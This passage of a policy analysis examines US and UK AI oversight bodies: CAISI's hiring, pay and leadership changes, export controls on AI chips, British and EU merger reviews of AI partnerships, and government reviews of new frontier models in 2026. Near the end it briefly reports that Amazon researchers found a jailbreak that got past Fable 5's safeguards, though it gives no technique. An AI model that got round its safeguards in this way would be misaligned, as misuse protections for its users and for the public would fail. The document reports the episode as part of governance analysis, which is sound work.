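The funding gap is about to widen. In October 2026 the British government announced another £120 million for UK AISI in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), without saying how many years the money would cover. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts this to $161 million. Spread over three years, it would add about $54 million a year, twice CAISI's entire 2027 request.

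### Routes into government

NIST can hire more freely than most federal agencies. It advertised technical jobs at CAISI on USAJOBS, the federal recruitment site, under direct-hire authority, which covers occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. Managers using this authority do not have to rank applicants, and veterans get no preference. NIST also has its own pay system, which ties raises to performance. For senior researchers, IFP points to special scientific posts that can pay above the ordinary ceiling, and to the excepted service, whose jobs are exempt from the usual competitive hiring rules.

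The centre can also borrow people. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows temporary assignments from outside bodies such as universities, and other federal agencies can lend employees while continuing to pay them. NIST also invites guest researchers, according to its *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, and one of the centre's teams takes part in a National Academies fellowship that takes applications twice a year. IFP wants Congress to create a NIST Foundation, a non-profit that could use private money to fund larger fellowship programmes. If AI companies contributed, they would be helping to pay the people who test their models, so the foundation would need strict rules on donors.

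IFP regards staff loans as stopgaps that could not sustain even the limited centre. Loans suit testing better than casework, because a visiting researcher can build a useful test in a year and leave the code behind, while a case officer on loan leaves just as they have learned what an ordinary filing looks like. An official on loan may also hesitate to sign a decision that their home department dislikes.

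Security rules further limit who can be hired. CAISI employs only American citizens. A second USAJOBS notice, for a cyber post, required applicants to hold a current top-secret clearance with access to intelligence material. That requirement suits former intelligence officers but excludes most researchers at AI companies. NIST could sponsor a clearance after hiring, but according to the notice, the job requires classified access immediately.

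UK AISI can hire technical staff of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. Only some posts require security vetting. The middle level of vetting usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten or more. A foreign researcher can therefore start on ordinary model testing long before qualifying for the most secret work. American AI companies employ many foreign researchers, so these hiring rules could matter as much as pay.

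Job security is weak at the American centre. The technical post is a temporary appointment that NIST may extend for up to four years. The recruit may also have to serve a one-year trial period, after which employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them serves the public interest. An employee can therefore lose the job because a manager forgets the certification or a political appointee withholds it. Under Gailmard and Patty's model, a tester on these terms would have little reason to learn how NIST keeps its files and more reason to learn skills that an AI company would pay for.

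### Pay in Washington, London and industry

UK AISI pays its technical staff a civil-service base salary plus a "technical talent allowance", which lets it raise pay without changing the government's salary bands. The Stack, a technology news site, described an advertisement for a safeguards analysis lead, published when the institute was still called the AI Safety Institute. The job offered a base of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000. That is about $141,000 to $181,000 at the October 2026 exchange rate, within the American range of $120,579 to $195,200.

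The British government also contributes 28.97% of an employee's base salary to their pension. This excludes the allowance, so for staff who receive much of their pay as an allowance, the contribution is well below 28.97% of total pay.

Both governments pay experienced AI researchers far less than the leading developers do, and neither can offer shares in a fast-growing company. They offer other benefits instead. UK AISI advertises early access to unreleased models, ample computing power, freedom to publish and contact with the Prime Minister's AI adviser. Such benefits should appeal most to Gailmard and Patty's "zealots", who accept lower pay in exchange for influence, but a government can withdraw them more easily than a salary. In June 2026, for example, the US administration stopped CAISI from publishing its model assessments, according to Transformer.

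UK AISI has lost some of its senior scientists and its permanent director. Its careers page identifies Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director. Transformer reported that in September 2025 the institute appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Larger teams can absorb such losses more easily. If one evaluator leaves a team of ten, the others can usually take over the work, but a team of two may lose half its knowledge of a test.

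### The layoff threat of 2025

In February 2025, Axios reported that the Trump administration was targeting the American institute in its mass firings of probationary employees, recent recruits who do not yet have full job protection. Most of the institute's staff were on probation because the institute was new. Axios could not tell whether the administration objected to their work or just found them easiest to fire. A week earlier, Vice President Vance had said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI.

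The plan was reported before anyone knew how many people would lose their jobs, so it shows that jobs were threatened but not how many were lost. Any new AI office would be similarly vulnerable. An order to fire probationary staff can remove nearly everyone at a two-year-old office, while an established reviewer would lose only its newest recruits. Specialists considering a government job will also have noticed the risk, and those with the best offers elsewhere have the least reason to take it. A legislature could reduce the risk by shortening probation for founding staff, but this would make it harder to remove poor performers.

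### Three heads in four months

The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. In April, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. According to Transformer, the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. But Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites an administration official who said Burns was still going through onboarding when the department decided to choose someone else. The new choice was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. A spokesman said Fall would bring scientific leadership.

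The two accounts differ on whether Burns had started, but the department's reason for changing its mind matters more. The department would have had a respectable reason for caution, since a director fresh from Anthropic would have had to oversee tests of Anthropic's models. Recusal could have dealt with much of that conflict, and the department did not mention it. If the true reason was the administration's quarrel with Anthropic, the harm extends beyond one appointment. There are so few frontier developers that an office that excludes people from one of them loses a sizeable share of the most qualified candidates. The remaining candidates may wonder which company will fall out of favour next.

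Fall resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reported on 21 July, in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had also become acting head of the centre. According to Morris, in *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment*, the Commerce Department gave no public reason for the resignation but said it expected to announce a permanent director within weeks. The centre still had no permanent director when the Associated Press published its report on 8 November.

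The Associated Press mentions other departures from the centre but gives no numbers or dates, so outsiders cannot tell whether the leadership changes caused them. The end of the loan or better offers from industry could also have caused them. The centre has kept some respected specialists, who in mid-2026 included Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. But an acting director who also runs all of NIST has little time for a small unit, and may be reluctant to make long commitments on a successor's behalf. Casework habits require such commitments, because a records system or a training programme takes years to show results.

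### Reporting to the White House

CAISSI is formally a research unit that answers to NIST's director, but it may also answer to the White House. Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. Both spoke anonymously to protect current staff from repercussions, and no published document confirms their account. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but replied that Trump had formally established his Super Intelligence Force and commissioned a report on the risks of AI. Four officials lead the force, which has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*.

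Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Others argue that the centre would gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being closer to the President, and both could be right. According to Transformer, the centre had played only a small part in the administration's decisions to restrict or delay new models, so its staff had little influence to lose. Staff who joined to affect policy might stay longer if the President's advisers read their work without editing it.

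A testing centre can be close to the head of government and still be independent. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the Prime Minister's AI adviser. It seems more important that staff can record a finding before anyone with a political interest sees it, and that the record survives. An informal reporting line is worse than a formal one here because it may leave no trace of who asked for a change. If the American centre ever made binding decisions, a developer that objected to one could also cite an undocumented conversation with the White House in court.

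As a low-cost safeguard, testers could sign and date their findings before a briefing and log any later change with the name of the person who requested it. Such a log would also have exposed BIS's unannounced changes to licence conditions.

### Expertise without power

More money would let CAISSI run more tests, and probably better ones, but it would not oblige anyone to act on the results. Transformer points out that no one in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to the centre. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives its mandate as making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations. It has no power to demand a model from a developer or stop a release.

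UK AISI has the same limitation despite a much larger budget, so comparing it with the American centre shows what money can do for a testing centre but not for a regulator. A bigger staff may still bring influence, since developers have more reason to share a model early with testers who find faults they have missed. That influence ends when a developer doesn't want to know about the faults or wait for the tests.

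In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers planned to give UK AISI binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should govern most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Under that policy, action on a British test result depends on a financial, medical or communications regulator having staff who can understand the finding and the legal authority to respond. Those staff are paid from other budgets, so adding £120 million to UK AISI's budget does not fund them.

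## Case reports of chip, data-centre and partnership deals

Unlike the testing centres, export and merger authorities can block deals, but they may not know enough about AI to tell which ones to block. Several cases since 2023 have tested them, starting with the most ambitious extension of American chip controls so far.

### The remote-access rule

American export controls did not cover cloud computing for most of its history. In January 2009 BIS advised that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese company that could not buy an advanced Nvidia chip could therefore lawfully rent one in Malaysia. In August 2026 the American government was still mapping how Chinese AI companies did this, according to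 Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026).

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), took effect on 19 November 2026. As in the Johor example, suppliers need a licence if they know that a data centre will give companies from China or the other listed places more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). The requirement covers exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. BIS decides each application on its merits, with no presumption for or against approval.

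A second control depends on the destination. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the data centre has no Chinese customers. BIS considers chips sent to these countries unusually likely to be diverted, and the Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Chips for American companies are exempt from this control if the supplier files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS must therefore read new filings even for the deals it exempts.

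Data centres already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) instead describes the 90 days as a grace period for pending chip sales. Morrison Foerster notes that goods in transit have a separate 30-day exemption.

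If BIS took 62 days, its 2025 average, an operator would have to apply by 17 December to expect an answer in time, and a rush of applications could lengthen the wait. Applying is not enough to meet the deadline, so the operator bears the consequences of any delay.

The rule also does not stop Chinese companies from building data centres in the United States and using them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. No chip leaves the country in that case, so BIS has no export to license.

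### A data centre with four tenants

BIS needs a fairly simple calculation to license a single shipment. The applicant adds up the TPP of every chip and enters the total on the application form, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. A licensing officer can check the total against the invoice.

A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, which assumes the chip can skip many of the zeros in a calculation. The export rules do not count this shortcut, so an officer who used the higher speed would double the TPP. Under the rules, 757 H200s have a combined TPP just below 12 million, and 758 exceed it.

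Suppose a company wants to ship 4,000 H200s to a data centre in Japan, which is not one of the five additional countries. The centre plans to rent the chips to four tenants.

| Tenant | Chips | TPP | What the officer must establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese bank | 1,300 | 20.6 million | That no listed company uses the chips through the bank |
| AI company registered in Singapore | 500 | 7.9 million | Whether its ultimate parent is in Shenzhen |
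| Singaporean cloud reseller | 1,200 | 19.0 million | Whether it passes 300 chips on to a company in Hangzhou |
| Chinese online retailer | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Whether the chips only recommend products |

The retailer is far above the threshold, but the rule exempts commercial recommender systems. The officer must therefore find out what software the retailer will run and whether it could later use the same chips to train a language model, neither of which can be determined from an invoice.

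The officer has to investigate who owns the AI company, because the rule depends on where its ultimate parent has its headquarters, which a Singaporean registration doesn't show. If a chain of holding companies owns the shares, the officer may need corporate records from several countries. The reseller is even harder to check, because the rule covers indirect access and the Hangzhou company may appear only in the reseller's own contracts.

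If the officer confirms both Chinese connections, the AI company has 7.9 million units and the Hangzhou company has 4.7 million. Neither reaches the threshold alone, but together they have 12.7 million, so the outcome depends on whether BIS adds up the shares of unrelated customers. The rule's introduction refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and for "an entity" in another, so an officer would need to settle the point from the operative provision and apply it consistently. Morrison Foerster advise companies to comment on how shares are aggregated before the consultation closes in January 2027.

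Whether a licence is needed can also change after the chips arrive. If BIS counts each customer separately, the AI company could still cross the threshold by renting another 258 chips. Crossing it would require a licence, even if the party holding the chips had no part in the original export. The applicant might then be a Japanese data-centre operator that has never dealt with BIS. The operator would have to notice the change before it could apply, and a reseller's customers can change every week.

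TPP also measures speed, not the total amount of computing. A tenant that rents 757 chips for a year stays below the threshold, although it gets almost 20 times as much computing as one that rents 2,000 chips for a week. At 40% of their top speed on 16-bit numbers, those 757 chips could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, close to the 10²⁵ at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The threshold is therefore low enough to catch most frontier training, but a developer willing to train more slowly could still do a lot of training below it.

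### A disputed gap for overseas subsidiaries

A Chinese company can also obtain chips abroad through a subsidiary. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence for sales to such subsidiaries, wherever they are. During 2025, however, some exporters began to doubt that the requirement still covered the most powerful chips.

The doubt arose from how BIS had arranged its rules. The export list separates advanced chips into a stronger ".a" group and a weaker ".b" group. Under the 2023 rule, a chip belongs to the ".a" group if it has a TPP of at least 4,800, or a TPP of at least 1,600 with enough of that performance packed into a small area, according to Fenwick's *BIS Publishes New FAQs Related to Updated Advanced Computing/Supercomputing Rules*. One provision originally covered sales of both groups to Chinese subsidiaries. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion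 Rule moved the ".a" chips into a new worldwide licence requirement. The BIS regulation from that month lists only ".b" chips in the old provision.

Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. An exporter who read the announcement and the rule together literally could then argue that BIS still required a licence to sell weaker chips to a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary but no longer required one for stronger chips, which nobody had intended.

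The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading on 31 May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It reasoned that the requirement for Chinese subsidiaries predated the AI Diffusion Rule, and that BIS had suspended only what that rule added. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) gave its clients the same history of how the requirement had moved from one section to another.

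BIS has the stronger legal case, because a promise not to enforce a rule does not repeal it. But the exporters' confusion was reasonable, since the only text that still covered ".a" chips was part of the rule that BIS had said it would not enforce. BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that they could keep using the chips they had until further notice. This spared customers who might have bought in good faith, but it meant that the clarification did not recover any computing power. It is unclear how many chips exporters sold relying on the supposed gap.

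This case required hardly any technical knowledge. BIS needed a lawyer to trace each provision of the AI Diffusion Rule before announcing that it would stop enforcing the rule. It then needed a page of guidance, which came about a year after the announcement. The November rule finally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule and restated the requirement for subsidiaries.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company, bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. In October 2025 The New York Times reported that the Commerce Department was investigating whether the company had helped Chinese customers evade export controls, and Singapore's police confirmed that they were also investigating it. Nvidia said it had found no sign that chips had been diverted. Thirteen months later, Stan reported that American officials still suspected the company of passing on chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion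 in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and describes scrutiny by policymakers but no charge or official finding against the company.

If Megaspeed sent advanced chips to China without a licence, it broke the export rules. If it kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, that was probably lawful before November 2026. But if Megaspeed's ultimate parent was based in China, every sale of advanced chips to Megaspeed since November 2023 would have needed a licence, even if the chips stayed where they were delivered.

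Investigators therefore need different evidence for each possibility. They can match serial numbers to machines to locate the chips, trace shareholdings to find out who owns the company, and use contracts and access logs to identify customers. A site visit might settle the first question but not the other two. A careful inquiry across several countries takes time, and investigators have good reason to keep it secret, so the investigation's length does not by itself show that BIS lacks staff. The 99 unfinished checks that the inspector general found in China and Hong Kong are firmer evidence of weak follow-up.

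Congress has also taken an interest in chip diversion. Nanos and colleagues describe a congressional hearing for Nvidia's chief executive, and they argue that trade statistics alone show large-scale diversion. The value of servers that China records as imports from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records as exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was shipped, so Taiwanese servers that reached China through a third country would produce this gap.

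That alone does not show smuggling, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Nanos and colleagues rely more on price. Servers arriving from Indonesia and Malaysia were worth $350,000 to $450,000 on average, which is about what a machine full of AI chips costs. Nanos and colleagues estimate that this trade was worth $11 billion or more in 2026. The prices make it likely that many of the servers contained AI chips, but customs data do not identify the model of chip or show whether the exporter had a licence. SemiAnalysis sells supply-chain data, so it benefits from attention to such discrepancies. Even so, BIS could use the same public figures to decide which companies to visit, at almost no cost.

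According to reports cited by Nanos and colleagues, by early December Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. If these reports are right, the threat of review has already stopped deals that BIS will now never have to review, probably including some harmless ones.

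### Nvidia's licences for China

BIS has also had to decide whether Nvidia may sell directly to China. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within earlier limits. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion in stock and purchase commitments. In July Nvidia said officials had assured it of licences, and the first arrived in August. The Financial Times reported that BIS began issuing them two days after Nvidia's chief executive met President Trump.

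Nvidia told investors that officials expected the government to receive at least 15% of the revenue from the licensed sales, although no regulation required this. The 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a licence application, so tying a payment to a licence raised an obvious legal problem. An experienced licensing officer would have known about the prohibition, but nothing in the public record shows that such knowledge affected the arrangement.

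Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter after the licences arrived, and it attributed the low sales to politics and Chinese competition.

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted a more formal policy in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). BIS had previously presumed it would refuse applications to send chips as powerful as the H200 to China. It would now consider them case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000, its memory bandwidth was below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and the applicant met several conditions.

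The independent laboratory tests must take place in the United States but may use a representative sample from each batch, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the company ships to American customers. The Chinese recipient must also have procedures to keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely.

Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the US government raised tariffs on the same class of chips at the same time. The tests must take place in the United States, so chips made in Taiwan have to enter the country before going to China, and the government can collect the tariff when they do. This achieves much of what the 15% payment was meant to, with a clearer legal basis.

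The January policy is more precise than the H20 arrangement, and an officer could apply most of it from documents. Some conditions remain hard to verify, because the laboratory can confirm what a chip does, but only the manufacturer knows its total American sales, and only someone with access to the Chinese data centre can tell who is using the chip. If a company sold a million H200s in the United States, the cap would allow 500,000 to go to China, about 660 times the number that triggers the remote-access rule. The policies do not contradict each other, since both routes require a licence, but the chip's technical risk alone cannot explain why the export cap is so much higher than the remote-access threshold.

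### Three British decisions on AI partnerships

For merger authorities, the hard part was often deciding whether an AI partnership counted as a merger at all.

Under British law, a merger can occur when one company gains "material influence" over another's policy, even without buying it outright. This influence may come from a minority shareholding, a board seat or a commercial agreement. De facto control and a controlling legal interest are the next two levels, and a move from one level to the next counts as a new merger. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal only if it has a sufficient connection with Britain. In 2024 this normally meant that the target had a British turnover above £70 million, or that the deal created or increased a share of at least 25% in the supply of some product or service.

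| Deal | Public inquiry opened | Decision | Days | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection | 24 April 2024 | 4 September 2024 | 133 | A merger, which the CMA cleared |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 24 April 2024 | 27 September 2024 | 156 | Outside the CMA's jurisdiction |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 8 December 2023 | 5 March 2025 | 453 | Influence since 2019, but no new merger |

In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all of the team at Inflection, an American chatbot developer, including two of its founders, and took a non-exclusive licence to its technology without buying the company. The CMA found that people and know-how could amount to a business, because the team and the licence together would let Microsoft continue what Inflection had been doing. It then cleared the deal, since Inflection's chatbot had very few British users and had struggled to keep them.

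Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, which agreed to use Amazon's cloud services and chips. The CMA lacked jurisdiction because Anthropic's British turnover was too low and the two companies' combined share of supply did not reach 25%. It therefore did not need to decide whether the deal gave Amazon material influence over Anthropic, and the case is not evidence either way on whether the partnership restricted competition.

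The CMA took far longer to assess the relationship between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars over several years and supplied most of OpenAI's computing power. The CMA opened its inquiry shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Sam Altman as chief executive, which raised questions about Microsoft's power over the company. The CMA concluded that Microsoft had probably gained material influence in 2019, too long ago for it to review. It still had to decide whether Microsoft's influence had since increased to de facto control.

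To decide whether Microsoft controlled OpenAI, the CMA had to establish how far OpenAI depended on Microsoft for computing power, which changed during the inquiry. In January 2025 Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity. The CMA decided in March that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, but warned that this did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns. Within eight months of that decision, the companies had renegotiated their agreement again.

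The CMA has 40 working days for the first phase of a merger review, and it met that limit in both the Inflection and Anthropic cases. But the period begins only when the CMA formally opens the case. Before that, it can spend months gathering facts with no legal limit, so the formal timetable leaves out much of the work that an unfamiliar kind of deal requires.

Parliament has changed the tests so that, since January 2025, the CMA has also been able to review a deal if one party has at least a 33% share of supply and more than £350 million in British turnover, and the other has some connection with Britain. Investments by large cloud companies in small AI developers are now more likely to meet the threshold. The CMA would still have to show material influence, which took longest in the OpenAI case.

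### The same partnerships in Brussels and Washington

The European Commission reached a similar result in June 2024, when it concluded that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. EU merger law requires control, so it does not cover a partner with only material influence.

The Commission had the expertise to review the Inflection deal but lost the power to do so. It considered the deal a merger, and seven member states asked it to investigate, although the deal was too small for their own merger rules. On 3 September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in another case that the Commission could not accept such requests. The states withdrew them, and the Commission dropped the matter two weeks later. Britain cleared the deal in a full first-phase decision the day after the judgment.

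Some EU member states can still call in small deals under their own laws and refer them to the European Commission. Italy did this when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software divides work among AI chips. The Commission cleared the purchase in December 2024.

In January 2024, the US FTC used its power to demand information for a study, ordering Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, to supply details of their partnerships. A staff report published a year later described rights to consultation, shares of revenue, and commitments by developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. The FTC did not use the study to rule on whether any deal was lawful, but gained a detailed account of how these contracts work, which staff could use to ask better questions about later deals.

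More recent deals have involved chip makers. The FTC cleared Nvidia's $5 billion investment in Intel in December 2025. That month Nvidia also agreed to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip designer, and hire its leaders, a deal that closely resembles Microsoft's with Inflection. According to Johnson, the Justice Department has also opened an antitrust investigation into Nvidia.

### Whether experience helped

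The Inflection decision is the best evidence that experience helped. The CMA already had a settled concept of what makes up a business, and applied it to an unfamiliar transaction within its normal time limit. An agency that had never reviewed mergers might have concluded that Microsoft had only hired some people. By publishing its reasoning, the CMA also warned companies about similar deals.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also benefited from experience, but to a lesser extent. Its remote-access rule reuses its existing country groups, performance measure and concept of an ultimate parent, so exporters and officers have less to learn. BIS has already published answers to common questions and instructions for claiming the exemption for American companies, though it warns that the instructions may change. A new AI office would have had to design the filing system as well as the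 rule.

But the rule came from the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The rule lists a BIS director as the contact for technical questions, so that director's division will have to explain choices that other departments made. Officials who apply a rule often know where it will be hard to administer, and those at BIS might have caught problems such as the uncertainty about unrelated tenants.

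In most of the American chip cases, political decisions mattered more than the quality of the casework. The government restricted H20 sales and allowed them again within four months, without any comparable change in the chip. In September 2025 BIS extended its controls to affiliates of companies on its restricted lists, then suspended the extension for a year in November (Federal Register, 2025). It loosened its policy on China in January 2026, eased controls for the United Arab Emirates in July and tightened them for Southeast Asia in November. Experienced officers can carry out such reversals faster than new officers can, but each reversal makes some of their precedents useless.

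Politics may also have affected the British decisions. The government replaced the CMA's chair six weeks before the agency ruled on Microsoft and OpenAI, as part of a campaign to make regulators support economic growth. The timing does not show that this influenced the outcome, and the CMA gave detailed legal reasons for its decision. OpenAI's computing arrangements also changed in the month the chair was replaced, which explains the outcome at least as well.

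Missing information was the main obstacle with Megaspeed and is likely to be the main one under the remote-access rule. BIS can hire engineers to calculate TPP, but it needs investigators and foreign partners to identify undisclosed shareholders and resellers' customers. It also needs to finish the checks it starts. The CMA had less trouble getting information because it can compel companies to answer, and the few large firms involved expected to deal with it again.

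These cases don't show how well a new office would have performed, because no new office decided a comparable deal. The British and European authorities also worked under different laws, so the difference in how they handled Inflection reflects their jurisdiction more than their skill.

### Which cases become public

Journalists report on only a handful of the export applications that BIS decides, usually large, disputed or suspect ones. If 1% of 30,000 decisions were bad, and the press reported one in ten of the bad ones but only one in a thousand of the good ones, it would report about 30 of each. About half of the reported decisions would then be bad, even though 99% of all decisions were good.

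Case reports can also undercount failures. If a buyer diverts chips and nobody notices, the case looks like a routine approval. Companies may keep quiet about a slow or mistaken review because they will soon need another licence, and those that do complain have an interest in blaming the agency.

The CMA's record is somewhat more representative because the agency publishes its formal merger decisions regardless of how newsworthy they are. But the public does not see the partnerships that officials considered briefly and decided not to pursue. BIS's licensing files are mostly confidential, so a fair test would need an auditor to trace the chips from a random sample of approvals.

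## American reviews of new models in 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had licensed goods for decades before the department applied export law to an AI model. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that made government review of new models voluntary, but ten days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national could use two Anthropic models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI limited the release of its own new model at the government's request. The table compares these cases with Anthropic's release of an earlier model in April.

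| | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June) | GPT-5.6 (June and July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First users | 12 companies, then about 40 more | The public (Fable 5) and selected partners (Mythos 5) | About 20 partners |
| Government testers | Unclear | American agencies and UK AISI before launch, CAISSI during the dispute | CAISSI |
| Legal power used | None | Export-control law | None |
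| Who decided | Anthropic, after consulting security agencies | The Commerce Secretary | OpenAI, after government requests |
| Public record | Company statements and press reports | Leaked letters, company statements and testimony to Congress | Company statements and press reports |

### Mythos Preview and the May agreements

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model could find unknown software flaws and combine them into working attacks. Its first 12 users were American technology and financial companies, which were meant to fix their own software before hackers found the same flaws. About 40 more American software companies then got access, in consultation with security agencies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

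Access was uneven within the government. The administration had ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, yet national security agencies worked with Anthropic on the release. Civilian departments that obeyed the order could not use the model, even as security officials helped place it with private companies.

The list of users then caused a dispute. Anthropic gave officials the names of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and the administration approved them. It later told officials that it had added about 50 others. The Washington Post, as summarised by Herrera and Nolan, reported that one was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China, and that discovering this damaged their trust in Anthropic. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government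 asked. An export licence would have named the permitted users and specified whether the holder could add more, but the informal approval apparently left each side to make its own assumptions.

On 5 May, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its earlier ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, some of them on models that were still unreleased. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

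These agreements gave CAISI access but no power over a release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the older agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, also did not provide for publishing results. NIST nevertheless described CAISI as the industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing.

### What Executive Order 14409 set up

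Four weeks later, the President gave the most important decision about new models to a different agency. Section 3 of the White House order covers models with advanced hacking abilities. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, 60 days to design a review scheme.

Their first task was to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting CISA, the White House's cyber and science advisers, and defence officials. The Treasury leads a separate clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing fixes. The Treasury has a prominent role partly because AI-assisted attacks endanger banks. That danger had already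 led Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to take charge of the administration's response to Mythos.

The second task was to design a framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" for early use. The government can have access for up to 30 days before those partners receive the model, so the public release may come later still. The designers had to consult NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI.

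Submitting a model under the scheme is voluntary, and section 3 gives no agency the power to stop a release. Its last paragraph says nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. But that paragraph limits only section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers departments hold under other laws. Commerce therefore kept whatever authority over AI models it already had under export law.

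The order also left much of the review process undefined. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order provides no new money, does not define a covered model, and leaves unclear which organisations should do the technical work. It limits how long the government can have access to a model but does not specify whether the developer gets a finding at the end. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that could help design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not be covered.

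### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic launched two versions of one model on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave selected partners Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes thousands of hours of pre-launch tests of Fable's safeguards by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch several times and that officials had not objected.

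Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised it with White House officials and Bessent on Thursday. At least five other companies called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). An Anthropic source said that at 1 p.m. on Friday the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both versions down. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. both were offline.

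The letter required a licence before any foreign national, in the United States or abroad, could have access, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it blocked access for everyone. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times (2026).

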